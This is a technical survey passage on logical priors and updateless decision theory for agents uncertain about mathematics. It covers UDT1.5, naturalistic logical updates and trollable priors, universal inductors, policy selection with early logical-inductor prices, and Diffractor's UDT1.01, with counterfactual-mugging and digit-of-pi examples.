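Slepnev suggested that a logical prior might be a probability distribution over theories that the agent's designers did not yet know to be inconsistent. Two such theories are Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom "the billionth digit of pi is even" and PA with the added axiom that the digit is odd. One of them is inconsistent, but nobody can tell which without a long calculation.

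### Two failures and a success

Benja Fallenstein and Christiano already had a way to spread probability over all consistent theories. It starts from an empty theory and goes through every possible axiom in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes the axiom, nothing changes. Otherwise, it adds either the axiom or its negation at random. The workshop first tried to include inconsistent theories by requiring only that a theory have no short proof of a contradiction.

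The weakened procedure can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 100 steps. Adding an axiom $A$ to the theory might produce a contradiction in 60 steps, and adding its negation might produce one in 70. The theory was therefore already inconsistent, but proving that takes about 130 steps, so the theory passed the test. The procedure can then add neither $A$ nor its negation. The group considered revising the earlier probabilities, but found it hard to guarantee that the probabilities would ever settle.

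The next attempt gave every complete theory a "quality" between 0 and 1, the probability that the theory satisfies a randomly chosen consistency constraint. Consistent theories have quality 1. A statement's quality is the highest quality of any theory containing it. Under this approach, $A$ counterfactually implies $B$ if "$A$ and $B$" has the same quality as $A$, meaning that at least one of the highest-quality theories containing $A$ also contains $B$.

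This definition gives absurd answers. We can consistently extend PA with the statement that PA is consistent, or with the statement that it isn't. Both extensions have quality 1, so PA counterfactually implies both its own consistency and its inconsistency.

The method that worked generates proofs in PA at random, with long proofs less likely than short ones, and discards the invalid ones. A valid proof of "$X$ implies $Y$" counts as an arrow from $X$ to $Y$. To judge an action, the method takes all the arrows from "the agent takes this action" to statements of the agent's utility. The probability of a given utility is the share of these arrows, by weight, that end there.

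Every arrow from the action the agent actually takes ends at the true utility. Other actions also have spurious arrows, like those that led the proof-searching agent to take five dollars instead of ten. But a spurious proof is long, because it typically has to simulate the whole agent to show that it doesn't take the action. If each extra symbol halves a proof's chance of selection, a proof 20 symbols longer counts for about a millionth as much. The method is still vulnerable to short spurious proofs, as in the 5-and-10 problem, where someone could rewrite the universe to make the spurious proof the shortest.

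This procedure does not require a consistent theory. One can sample proofs from PA plus the axiom that the digit is even, and from PA plus the axiom that it is odd, then add up the results, weighting each theory as one chooses. Whichever theory is inconsistent proves every statement, but a proof that exploits the contradiction has to include the calculation of the digit and so has very little weight.

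### UDT1.5

A prior that is never updated handles counterfactual mugging but not the plain bet. Suppose the agent wins $150 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd, and it gives the two theories equal weight. If it can only accept or decline, accepting is worth $25 on average, so it accepts without checking the digit.

Slepnev's remedy came from an unfinished proposal of Dai's called UDT2, after updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses what program to run next. Slepnev called the combination UDT1.5. It needs a program $U$ that returns the agent's utility, and a set of weights on theories $T_1, T_2, \dots$, which may be incomplete or inconsistent. The agent then searches for the program $B$ with the highest expected utility, runs $B$, and does whatever $B$ outputs. The probability of utility $u$ given $B$ is

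$$P(U=u \mid \text{agent runs } B),$$

which means the chance that a random valid proof, from a theory drawn by weight, proves "if the agent runs $B$, then $U=u$", given that it proves a statement of this form for some utility.

With programs to choose from, "calculate the digit first" becomes an option that the agent can evaluate before calculating anything:

| Problem and program | Dollars if the digit is even | Dollars if the digit is odd | Average |
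|---|---|---|---|
| Bet: accept without calculating | 150 | −100 | 25 |
| Bet: calculate, accept only if even | 150 | 0 | 75 |
| Mugging: pay whenever Omega asks | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Mugging: calculate, refuse if even | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages in the table can be computed without knowing the digit. In the theory with an even digit, a short proof shows that the calculating program wins the bet, because it calculates digits correctly and this digit is even by axiom. When the agent actually runs the program, it calculates the true digit and declines if that digit is odd. In the mugging, calculating gains nothing, as in the successor argument.

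The algorithm can also use observations by passing them to $B$. But Slepnev claimed success only "given a suitable prior", and his notes don't settle which theories should be on the list or how to weight them.

### Treating a proof as an observation

In *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016), Demski wanted an updateless agent to behave like an ordinary updating agent wherever impossible worlds don't affect real ones. Omega's predictions are one way they can. A prior that gave every sentence probability one half would not achieve this, because it would contain no connection between finding a proof of a sentence and that sentence being true.

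His condition concerns a *partition of truth*, a finite set $S$ of sentences of which exactly one is true. Write $[S]$ for the sentence that asserts this, and $\Box$, as before, for "provable in PA". A prior $P$ has a naturalistic logical update if, for every genuine partition,

$$\sum_{\phi\in S} P(\phi \mid \Box[S]) = 1.$$

In the simplest case, $S$ contains only a theorem $\phi$, and the condition requires that $P(\phi\mid\Box\phi)=1$. When the agent learns that a proof of $\phi$ exists, it becomes certain of $\phi$ by ordinary conditioning. The proof can come from any source, including the agent's own theorem prover, whose results the agent can observe like those of any other machine.

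Demski meant this to resolve a paradox that Christiano had raised in a 2014 report. MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes Christiano's project as a workable way to give probabilities to mathematical sentences while relaxing the requirement of logical consistency. *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* explains the paradox, in which two agents investigate whether a property holds of every whole number. The weaker agent can't prove even the small cases, so it looks them up and treats each as evidence for the general claim. The stronger agent has already deduced the small cases and gives them probability 1. Looking them up can't raise its confidence in the general claim, so it must spend resources to look up harder ones.

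As an invented example, suppose each agent starts with probability one half for the general claim, and that if the claim is false, each case still has an independent even chance of holding. After two successful cases, the weaker agent's probability is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times 0.25}=0.8,$$

while the stronger agent is still at 0.5. With a naturalistic update, the stronger agent would have started out uncertain about the small cases too. Its own proofs would then have counted as evidence, and it would also have reached 0.8.

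The post on old evidence questions whether this is a paradox, since the stronger agent may know other reasons why the small cases hold and so have less need of the general claim to explain them. A reader answered that this depends on the reasons. If one explanation covers the first two cases and no others, the stronger agent is right to learn little from them. But if every case has its own unrelated explanation, the run of successes looks like a coincidence, and the general claim should become more probable. The reader's point seems right, and it means that the stronger agent loses something when it treats its own deductions as if it had always known them.

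Demski constructs the prior by drawing sentences at random from a distribution $\mu$ that gives every sentence positive probability, and accepting each one that is consistent with those already accepted. A sentence's prior probability is its chance of ending up among the accepted sentences. A full consistency test would be uncomputable, so Demski checks only a sentence's basic logical structure and its claims about provability, using a provability logic called GLS.

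GLS contains the principle $\Box\phi\to\phi$, which means that whatever PA proves is true. Once "PA proves that the digit is odd" is on the list, "the digit is even" can't be added, which gives the required update. Before that, the prior can still give weight to an even digit because it doesn't encode which sentences PA proves.

This trust in PA's proofs avoids the problem that Löb's theorem posed for the proof-searching agents, because the prior's principles lie outside PA and go beyond what PA can prove. It does not extend to everything derived by the prior's own stronger rules.

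### Misleading a mathematician with true theorems

In a follow-up, *All mathematicians are trollable*, Demski proved that priors of this kind have a serious defect. Someone who shows the agent only valid proofs can push its probability for an undecided sentence close to 0 or 1, and back again.

The simplest version, due mainly to Garrabrant, applies to a computable prior that obeys basic logic and updates on theorems directly. Take a sentence $x$ that the agent is unsure about. There must be some theorem $t$ for which $P(t\mid x)\le\tfrac12$, since otherwise the prior could be used to separate what PA proves from what it refutes, which no program can do. Now show the agent "$x$ implies $t$". This is a theorem because $t$ is one. Learning it removes the possibility that $x$ is true and $t$ false, so the odds on $x$ become

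$$\frac{P(x\text{ and }t)}{P(\text{not }x)} \le \frac12\cdot\frac{P(x)}{P(\text{not }x)}.$$

Ten theorems of this sort reduce a probability of 1/2 to less than 1 in 1,000. The same trick in reverse raises the probability. Demski's proof for naturalistic updates uses the same principle, with slightly different conditions on $x$. An agent could also mislead itself if it happened to search for proofs in an unfortunate order.

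In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, Demski describes the resulting conflict. The best methods for logical uncertainty adjust beliefs in ways other than Bayesian conditioning. An agent that foresees these adjustments will want to remove them, because they lower its expected utility according to its current beliefs. If it replaces them with Bayesian updates on theorems, a troll can manipulate it. The agent may accept this risk, but only because it assigns negligible probability to a sequence of proofs that a troll could easily produce. Demski asks whether rational agents should have beliefs about such expressive logics at all, though he thinks giving up logic would be an unsatisfying answer.

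Eisenstat found a solution, which Demski wrote up in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The solution keeps the random list of sentences but requires them only to be consistent by basic logic, and treats the list as the order in which the agent will learn things. When a sentence comes up as the $n$th theorem, the agent conditions on its being *the $n$th sentence on the list*. Until the agent settles a sentence $x$, either $x$ or its negation could come next, so the probability of $x$ stays between $\mu(x)$ and $1-\mu(\text{not }x)$. Demski also gives a proof that the probabilities converge to a limit that depends only on which theorems the agent eventually sees, not on their order.

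This protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* pointed out that the values of $\mu$ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a value of 0.01 or more. A troll may be able to move the probabilities of all the others through almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Eisenstat's prior shows that a computable Bayesian prior over mathematics can converge, but Demski's account of the prior is about belief and doesn't apply it to counterfactual mugging.

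Demski had meanwhile lost confidence in his own reason for wanting naturalistic updates. As he explains in *Questioning GLS-coherence*, an agent planning ahead imagines its future self *holding a proof* of $x$, and his prior allows this without $\Box x$ being true. To go from seeing a proof to accepting $\Box x$, the agent would need a special channel from its own theorem prover, which other theorem provers would not automatically share. The prior was meant to avoid Christiano's paradox by treating internal and external proofs alike, but it therefore didn't quite do so.

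He also decided that he had asked for too much. He had wanted the agent's future beliefs to match its present conditional probabilities, but to endorse its future self's plans, it only has to trust that self's judgement. If $f$ stands for the future beliefs,

$$P\big(\phi \mid P_{\text{new}}=f \text{ and } f(\phi)=p\big)=p.$$

An agent that learns only that its later, better-informed self will give $\phi$ a probability of 0.9 should adopt 0.9 now, even if it doesn't know what calculation will lead there. Demski suggested that the fixed prior could then be very crude, as long as it includes this trust in a good method of learning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to the question of when agents preserve their own properties and sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

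### Inductors that see no theorems

A logical inductor learns well, but it has no fixed prior to return to, as Garrabrant found with the hidden bit. A Bayesian agent's current beliefs are its prior conditioned on what it has seen, so it can always recover the prior by removing the condition. A logical inductor's prices change both because it sees new theorems and because its traders run for longer, so removing the theorems would not restore its earlier prices. The prices from an early day also may not form a probability distribution.

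Garrabrant designed *Universal inductors* hoping to fix this. At every stage, a universal inductor is a probability distribution over infinite bit strings. It receives no theorems as input. To make it reason about PA, we let the bits stand for sentences and condition on the bits for PA's theorems being 1. Conditioning on the theorems of another consistent theory makes it reason about that theory instead, so the unconditioned distribution looks like the missing prior.

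He then explained in *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* why it isn't. His proposal had the inductor score whole policies, where a policy maps the logical facts the agent might later derive to an action. But a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory it is in, not about the results of computations. A short program can produce all the digits of pi, while a string that agrees with pi for a very long time and then departs from it needs a much longer program. A powerful universal inductor therefore expects a string that starts like pi to continue like pi, even if nobody has told it about arithmetic.

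Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* gives an example in which an inductor's answer changes although the stated evidence stays the same. If we condition a universal inductor on the first part of PA, enough to define pi and large numbers, we can ask for the probability that the $10^{100}$-th binary digit of pi is 1. On day 10 the answer is at best about 50 per cent. On day $10^{100}$, with the same condition, it is close to 0 or 1, because traders have calculated the digit by then and bet on it. Their knowledge is spread through the prices, and we can't ask the inductor what it would have believed if the calculation had come out differently.

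Benson-Tilsen called the missing object a *thin* logical prior. Computing it more precisely would not add new mathematical facts to it. It would still have to represent the consequences of different policies, and allow for policies that use long calculations. It may contain some mathematics from the start, because the agent never has to update on facts it always knew. Benson-Tilsen doubted that the problem had a purely mathematical solution, since the right counterfactuals may depend partly on human judgement. Christiano replied that there ought at least to be a prior that isn't actively bad. He was more interested in the hidden learning itself, because some traders might predict badly to influence whoever relies on the prices.

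### Whether a world with another digit exists

In 2018, after discussions with Demski, a contributor to the Alignment Forum made the more radical suggestion that the same facts may mean nobody can build a prior that is properly uncertain about a digit, because there is no coherent world in which that digit is different.

The argument starts with a universal inductor in the limit of unlimited running time. The agent conditions it on a long initial run of pi's binary digits. Omega then offers a counterfactual mugging on a very distant digit. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for 1 dollar. If it is 1, Omega gives the agent 2 dollars, provided the agent would have paid after a 0. The inductor is already nearly certain of the digit. If the digit is 1, a policy of paying after a 0 has an expected cost near zero and an expected gain of nearly 2 dollars, so the agent adopts it. If the digit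 is 0, the agent refuses to pay and loses nothing.

Omega can't block this just by imagining a world where the agent's calculations give the other digit, because an inductor doesn't keep its knowledge of pi in one place. Its traders include every efficient method of calculation, including methods nobody has invented yet, encrypted calculations, statistical estimates, and programs that check their own working and report tampering. To make all of them consistent with the other digit, Omega would have to falsify everything connected with the digit, then everything connected with that, until all of mathematics was false. The post compares this to asking what a program that relies on a standard theorem about matrices would do if the theorem failed.

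Omega could instead alter only the calculations it recognises. Suppose the true digit is 1, and two inductors are equally confident of this. The first relies mostly on traders whose methods Omega can't recognise, so it still believes the digit is 1 in Omega's imagined world. It would therefore pay, and Omega rewards it. The second relies on methods that Omega can alter, so it comes to believe the digit is 0, would refuse to pay, and gets nothing. The post considers this unfair because Omega is rewarding a style of calculation. On this view, the agent should care about controlling the computation that the predictor runs, not about impossible worlds.

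This strengthens Dai's earlier complaint that the result depends on how Omega edits the program, but it doesn't affect the version of the mugging that a reader proposed in reply to this post, in which Omega edits nothing.

Another commenter disputed the first step, arguing that an inductor can't predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently, and that counterfactual mugging over mathematics was always about questions the agent can't answer in advance. This is wrong about the inductor's limit, which gives the true string of digits a positive probability, so its predictions converge on that string. But no computer can calculate that limit. Benson-Tilsen's example applies to an inductor that someone could run, which is still uncertain on day 10. The argument from entangled traders is therefore strongest when the agent has already been able to work out the digit, and an agent that fixes its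 policy early enough still faces the original problem.

The post also argues that updatelessness calls for less ignorance than one might think. Suppose an auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it 75 per cent of the time. Omega runs a mugging on the second bit, with 2 dollars for a 1 if the agent would pay 1 dollar on a 0. Always paying is worth

$$\tfrac12\times2-\tfrac12\times1=0.5.$$

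Suppose the agent looks at the auxiliary bit before choosing its policy. If the bit is 1, paying is worth $0.75\times2-0.25\times1=1.25$. If it is 0, paying is worth $0.25\times2-0.75\times1=-0.25$, so the agent refuses. Its average payoff is $\tfrac12\times1.25=0.625$, an eighth of a dollar more than it would get without looking.

The gain depends on Omega keeping the auxiliary bit at its real value when it imagines the second bit as 0. Suppose Omega instead always imagines both bits as 0. If the agent sees that the auxiliary bit is 1, it can't affect what Omega predicts, and if it sees a 0, paying still looks like a loss of 0.25. It refuses in both cases and gets nothing. If it had chosen its policy before looking, it could have resolved to pay only when the auxiliary bit is 0. Omega would then award the 2 dollars every time the second bit is 1, and the agent would average $1-0.375=0.625$.

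The post proves the general rule for ordinary probabilities. Learning information that stays the same in every case Omega imagines can never lower the value of the best policy, so the agent should learn it before choosing. The proof doesn't strictly hold for mathematics, but if the agent applied the rule there, it would update on every fact that stays the same in Omega's imagined world. It would then need a prior only over the facts that Omega varies, but it would have to know which facts those are.

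### When the prior is wrong

Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that even a well-defined logical prior may be a bad one. An ordinary Bayesian agent with poor initial beliefs can usually hope that evidence will correct them. An updateless agent keeps judging its policies by its initial beliefs, so an early mistake about mathematics may lead it to follow a foolish strategy forever.

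Counterfactual mugging shows how an agent that never updates its prior over mathematics could keep losing money. Suppose the prior assigns 2 per cent probability to a mathematically impossible statement, and Omega bases a new mugging on that statement every day. Under this prior, the expected value of a policy of paying is $0.02\times10{,}000-0.98\times100=102$ dollars a day. In fact the agent loses 100 dollars a day, and it keeps paying even after seeing a proof that the statement is false, because its policy already provides for that case.

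UDT1.5 partly limits the damage, since an agent that calculates before an ordinary bet doesn't have to rely on its initial weights for the answer. But the agent still uses those weights to decide whether calculating is worthwhile. If they undervalue calculation, the agent may never do the calculation that would have shown the mistake.

Wyeth accepts that someone might construct a prior under which almost all commitments look bad until the agent knows a good deal. He suggests instead starting with an agent that follows evidential decision theory and letting it rewrite itself. It would commit to policies using everything it knew at the time, including mathematics it had already worked out. It should do well in any Newcomb-like problem that it foresaw. But it would refuse Omega if it had learned the digit before it thought of committing.

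Wyeth concedes that this agent could repeat the updateless agent's mistakes if it were free to rewrite itself from the moment of its creation, when it knows almost nothing. But it may have to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should rewrite itself at all, and he expects that delay to help in practice.

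## Choosing a policy from early beliefs

A logical inductor has no fixed prior to return to, but an agent can run one briefly and use its early prices to choose a policy. The policy then uses everything the inductor computes later. Demski, writing as abramdemski, proposed this in 2017 in the post where he modelled a weak predictor as a market stopped early. He called it a dirty hack that gives little insight into updatelessness, though it handled more of the standard problems at once than any other hack he knew of.

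### The procedure

On day $n$ the agent can run the inductor as far as $P_n$. It also looks at a much earlier state, $P_m$, where $m=f(n)$ and $f$ grows slowly. Demski's example is $f(n)=\log n$, which with logarithms to base 2 makes $m$ about 20 on day 1,000,000. A policy here is a program that takes the prices $P_n$ and returns an action. From a finite set $\Pi_n$ of policies, the agent picks

$$\text{best}_n=\arg\max_{p\in\Pi_n}\ \mathbb{E}_m\big(U(x)\mid f(x)=m \text{ and the policy on day } x \text{ is } p\big)$$

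and then takes whatever action this policy returns when given $P_n$.

The formula refers to an unspecified day $x$ because $n$ may be too long a number for the day-$m$ market to price sentences about it usefully. The agent therefore asks which policy does best on a day whose early state is day $m$, whichever day that is. When the policy runs, it can look up sentences about the actual day.

One available policy is to take the action with the highest expected utility according to $P_n$, as an ordinary logical inductor agent does. The agent can therefore choose to update wherever updating looks best according to its early beliefs.

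The agent also occasionally tries a random policy, on days that the day-$m$ market cannot predict. This gives it accurate estimates for policies it would otherwise never follow, so it learns to take the ten in the 5-and-10 problem. Unlike Garrabrant's equal predictor, a predictor that runs the market for longer than $m$ days can foresee these experiments.

The set of policies has to grow slowly. If the early market compared many policies that it could barely evaluate, the policy with the highest estimate would usually be overrated. If the set grows slowly enough, a trader can find all the policies with estimates near the highest and profit by betting against them until the bias disappears. Demski expected some growth rate to work but did not calculate it.

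### Three problems

In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, suppose the predictor, Omega, can run the market to day $\sqrt n$, which is day 1,000 when $n$ is 1,000,000. The agent could compute Omega's forecast exactly, but it chooses its policy using the prices of day 20, when the market is still uncertain about the forecast. Omega can repeat that choice and respond to it, so the day 20 prices make a full box likely if the policy is to one-box. If Omega fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent, the best policy is to one-box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time, which earns about 1,000,050 dollars on average. If Omega instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability it gives one-boxing, the best policy is always to one-box.

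In logical counterfactual mugging, where the parity of a digit of pi replaces the coin toss, the early market assigns each parity a probability of about 1/2, and the agent adopts a policy of paying regardless of what $P_n$ turns out to contain.

In an ordinary bet on the digit, the agent should use the later prices. Take the earlier bet, which wins 150 dollars on an even digit and loses 100 on an odd one. Judged by the early prices, the best policy is to accept only when $P_n$ favours an even digit, provided that the early prices make it likely that the digit will be known by day $n$. The agent therefore does what Slepnev designed UDT1.5 to do, without needing a list of inconsistent theories.

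| Problem | Policy chosen on day $f(n)$ | Average in dollars | Average when acting on $P_n$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent simulates predictor, 95% cutoff | One-box slightly more than 95% of the time | 1,000,050 | 1,000 |
| Logical counterfactual mugging | Pay whenever Omega asks | 4,950 | 0 |
| Bet on the digit | Accept only if $P_n$ favours an even digit | 75 | 75 |

An agent that uses policy selection also refuses to pay the blackmailer, because the chance of disaster is the same under either policy. For the prisoner's dilemma, Demski guessed that agents of this kind might settle on something like NicerBot.

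Demski said that the method fails on Troll Bridge, though he credited the argument mainly to Eisenstat and had not checked it in detail. The argument is that if $f$ grows at all, the early market eventually has the Löbian proof that crossing leads to disaster, and the agent stops crossing. A slow $f$ only delays this. Christiano doubted the argument and suggested checking what happens when a trader with 90 per cent of the wealth wants to cross. Demski granted that, as with an ordinary logical inductor agent, the answer might depend on whether the inductor becomes certain of a sentence as soon as it is proved.

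### How early is early enough

The procedure does not specify how slowly $f$ should grow. The agent pays in the mugging only if the early market gives an odd digit a probability above 1/101. If $f$ grows too fast, the market has already calculated the digit by day $f(n)$ and the agent refuses. With a slower $f$, the agent also pays when the digit is easier to calculate, but it takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. Demski regarded this as a real trade-off, because an agent that pays even when the facts are easier to calculate has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

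The bet on the digit shows how a state that is too early can produce a foolish policy. Suppose the early market thinks that the later prices will favour the correct parity with probability only $a$. Following them is then worth

$$\tfrac12\big(150a-100(1-a)\big)=125a-50$$

dollars. This is less than the 25 dollars for accepting outright whenever $a$ is below 0.6. An agent whose early market has so little confidence in later calculation will accept every bet, including the ones that $P_n$ shows it is certain to lose.

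Sometimes there is no obvious place to stop between too early and too late. In a comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski gave the example of a mugging on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, and asked how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should use. Suppose the number has about 100 digits, and Omega pays 10,000 dollars if it is prime and asks for 100 if it isn't. Roughly one number in 230 of that size is prime, so if the market's prices reflect only the number's size, refusing is the better policy. If they also reflect that the number is odd, the chance rises to about one in 115, which is still too low. Ruling out divisibility by 3 raises it to about one in 77, and paying becomes the better policy. A full test may then show that the number is composite, and the agent would again refuse.

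Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide then how to respond. Demski answered that an inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo suggested adding a layer, so that the market on day $f(f(n))$ determines how the agent uses the market on day $f(n)$, which in turn determines how it uses $P_n$. Martín Soto, who had worked on such schemes with Demski, replied that extra layers protect better against learning too much but leave more of the decision to a very early market with worse beliefs. He argued that no general solution exists, because an agent could know exactly which facts to ignore only if it had already thought about them or had a lucky prior.

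Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that has a prior and only wants to maximise expected value according to it. But he argues that in complex environments such agents probably do worse on average, because they are stuck with bad priors and coordinate less well with one another. In the discussion, a reader proposed a rule that an agent should act on information when that helps and otherwise act as if it didn't have it. Soto thought only a completely updateless agent could be immune to harmful information in this way, and he considered complete updatelessness a mistake. The rule also requires the agent to judge what helps, which it has to do from some particular state of belief.

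Demski's answer to Ngo was to look for a method that respects human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. An agent that is too updateless may give control to beings we don't think exist, while one that updates too much may miss valuable cooperation. This is a reasonable guide for a designer, but it doesn't give a formula for $f$.

An agent may also have trouble knowing that a fact is hard to compute. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* described an agent that searches short proofs and faces a predictor that searches medium-length ones. The mugging depends on a fact that only a long proof can settle. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. That would require proving that no medium-length proof settles the fact, and an agent too weak to settle the fact is also too weak to prove this. Demski answered that a logical inductor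 could guess the difficulty from experience or from assumptions used in cryptography. The commenter agreed that this might work, and suggested that the agent spend a small fixed time using the inductor's prices to choose a successor program, which amounts to policy selection.

*Open-minded updatelessness* addresses poor early beliefs differently, by letting the agent write a new prior when it thinks of possibilities it had never considered. The agent cannot do this by ordinary conditioning, because its old prior gave those possibilities no probability. Writing a new prior could save the agent from a policy chosen in ignorance, but others might exploit the agent by deciding what it becomes aware of and when. The post shows that in general such an agent cannot be both optimal by its prior and safe from this kind of exploitation.

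### Gains that do and don't depend on the odds

How much information the early state needs depends on whether the problem is what Demski calls all-upside or mixed-upside. Agent simulates predictor is all-upside because the agent that follows the policy also gains from it. The early market's prices have to reflect that the predictor will respond to the policy, but choosing the policy doesn't require weighing one possible world against another. Demski later described this as being updateless "without uncertainty". Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside because the agent accepts a loss in one branch for a gain in another. The early market therefore also needs odds for the digit, and these change as it does more computation.

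One reader objected that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. When the agent one-boxes, the self that faced an empty box no longer exists, whereas the self that pays Omega exists whatever it does. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment definitely improves things by ruling out some possible worlds, while a mixed-upside commitment rules them out as a gamble.

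Demski thought it plausible that an agent needs a separate mechanism for each type. Asymptotic decision theory handles only the all-upside type, while policy selection handles both as far as $f$ allows. When a reader later asked about progress, Demski said that he still used the distinction but that it hadn't yet led to significant progress.

Another reader repeated the case for binding oneself in advance and concluded that theories that don't pay are a waste of time, because an AI wouldn't keep them for long. Demski replied that reflective consistency might be incompatible with logical uncertainty, in which case researchers would have to find another way to get what they wanted from reflective consistency.

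In the same discussion, a reader suggested that the agent should consider how Omega chose its mathematical fact, instead of recreating its own past ignorance of that fact. Demski objected that this would make the agent pay 10 dollars for a million in a world that it had always considered incredibly unlikely, merely because Omega considered it likely. The reader conceded the point, but noted that Omega's method still matters, since nobody should pay an Omega that searches for complicated false statements. Demski added that it matters whether the agent chooses a policy for one mugging or for many. If Omega selects true and false sentences equally often, a policy of paying may be profitable overall even if it sometimes requires paying over "P and not P".

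### Handing control to a better-informed successor

Garrabrant explained in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* why it is harder to be updateless about mathematics than about ordinary observations. In the standard models, the agent knows all of mathematics from the beginning. It chooses a rule for responding to observations, and its later selves can follow the rule without thinking. An agent that learns mathematics cannot write such a rule for everything it might prove. It instead has to choose a program that will become more capable than itself, without understanding what that program will do.

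Garrabrant argued that a reflectively consistent agent needs a single centre of control for its whole life. That centre has to be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the powerful later agent has to keep acting on its behalf. Policy selection meets this requirement crudely, by fixing the policy permanently. Demski conceded that a more convincing agent could keep thinking about which policy to use and still have some form of reflective consistency.

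Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, attempted to turn updateless decision theory into an algorithm for an agent with limited computing power. The opening post of *UDT1.01* shows why such an agent can't choose a complete policy at the start. With $|A|$ possible actions, $|O|$ possible observations and $n$ steps, the number of policies is roughly

$$|A|^{|O|^n}.$$

With two actions, two observations and ten steps, the agent can find itself in 1,023 different situations before the end, so there are $2^{1023}$ policies, or about $9\times10^{307}$. No search is guaranteed to find the best policy without checking them all, because for any policy, some possible environment rewards it and punishes all others. Diffractor therefore restricts the kinds of environment the agent may face and has the agent improve individual actions, accepting that the result may be worse than the best overall policy.

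The agent then needs a rule for when to rely on its earlier beliefs. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* starts from the usual reason for waiting. If $\mathbb{E}_1$ is the agent's expectation now and $\mathbb{E}_2$ its expectation later, then

$$\mathbb{E}_1\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_2(U\mid a)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_a\ \mathbb{E}_1\big[\mathbb{E}_2(U\mid a)\big].$$

In the bet on the digit, the left side is 75 dollars and the right side is 25. But the inequality supports waiting only if committing to an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects its later self to assign to that action. This condition fails when an opponent can see a present commitment but is not clever enough to foresee a later choice. It also fails when the agent can predict that its later self will misjudge an action's consequences.

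Diffractor proposes using the beliefs of the latest self that could still have made a binding commitment and had not yet seen the effects of the decision. In a digit mugging, this is the latest self that didn't know the digit. A self that has just learned the digit considers the question settled, and a much earlier self would prefer to let a better-informed later self make the commitment. Selves that calculated a different digit can't bind this one, and there may be no fact about what they would believe. The rule lets the early state vary between decisions, whereas $f$ sets the same delay for all of them. The direct consequences of a decision can still outweigh the earlier self's commitment if they turn out to be far more important than that self expected.

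### Asking an old state a new question

To use this rule, the agent must know what its earlier self would have believed about a situation that self never considered. An ordinary logical inductor's prices don't provide this, because on day $n$ they cover a list of sentences whose length grows only polynomially with $n$, while the number of possible questions about what to do in each future situation grows exponentially. The agent also can't go back and price one more sentence separately, because the inductor has to find all its prices together. The inductor would also have to work out every bet a trader might place in answer to every possible question, to keep the trader within its budget.

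Diffractor wanted the early state to be a procedure that takes a question, runs for a while and returns a probability. If the procedure ran long enough to calculate the answer, it could bring in later knowledge. Diffractor therefore lets the running time grow only in proportion to the length of the question. Writing "a trillion" as a numeral takes 13 digits and "a quadrillion" takes 16, so the procedure gets hardly any more time for the quadrillionth digit of pi than for the trillionth, and far too little to calculate either.

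An agent following this rule pays when the mugging depends on the trillionth digit of pi, even if it can now calculate that digit. It doesn't pay when the mugging depends on the third digit, because its early self already knows that pi begins 3.14. It also doesn't pay when the mugging depends on the parity of 206,892,346, because anyone who has read the number can see that it is even. Diffractor argued that requiring more ignorance than this would be unfair, because the agent needs about that much time just to understand the question.

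The limit depends on how Omega writes the question. In unary notation, a billion is written as a billion ones, so a question about the billionth digit of pi is at least a billion symbols long. The early procedure then gets about as much time to think as it takes to read the question out, so it can calculate the digit and refuse to pay. Diffractor counted this as a useful feature, because a designer can allow longer thinking by encoding a problem inefficiently. The rule's boundary between too early and too late therefore depends partly on notation, and the same mugging on the same digit can have two different answers.

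### Pricing sentences floor by floor

To build an inductor that can answer questions in this way, Diffractor pictured a hotel with infinitely many floors, in which every sentence of length $n$ has a room on floor $n$. Each floor therefore contains finitely many sentences. On day $m$ a trader collects money from a bank on the ground floor and works its way up, placing bets. When it bets on floor $n$, it may use the price of a sentence $\psi$ on day $m'$ only if

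$$|\psi|\le n \quad\text{and}\quad m'\le m,$$

where $|\psi|$ is the length of the sentence. No price depends on a longer sentence or a later day. To price a sentence of 20 symbols on day 7, the inductor has to solve at most $20\times7=140$ finite problems, one for each floor and day up to that point.

Each trader's budget is also local. On any floor, a trader can spend the money it brought from the floor below plus any it left there the day before. It then leaves some of what remains on that floor and takes the rest upstairs. When a proof shows that one of its old bets has won, the bank pays it on the ground floor the next day. A trader on a high floor can therefore send 5 dollars down by buying five shares in a long but obviously true sentence, which the bank will later redeem for 5 dollars.

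The general version replaces the floors with a *dependency structure*. This consists of an infinite, partially ordered collection $P$ of bundles and a function $c$ that assigns each sentence on each day to a bundle. If $c(\phi,n)\ge c(\psi,m)$, bets on $\phi$ on day $n$ may use the price of $\psi$ on day $m$. In the hotel, $c(\phi,m)$ is the pair $(|\phi|,m)$. Diffractor requires five conditions, where $S$ is the set of all sentences:

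| Condition | In symbols | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Only finitely many bundles lie below any bundle | $\{y : y\le x\}$ is finite | A price depends on finitely many others |
| Another bundle lies above every bundle | for each $x$ there is some $y>x$ | Unspent money always has somewhere to go |
| Each bundle contains finitely many sentences, and at least one | $c^{-1}(x)$ is finite and nonempty | Each pricing problem is finite |
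| No price depends on a later day | $c(\phi,n)\ge c(\psi,m)$ implies $n\ge m$ | Traders cannot use information from the future |
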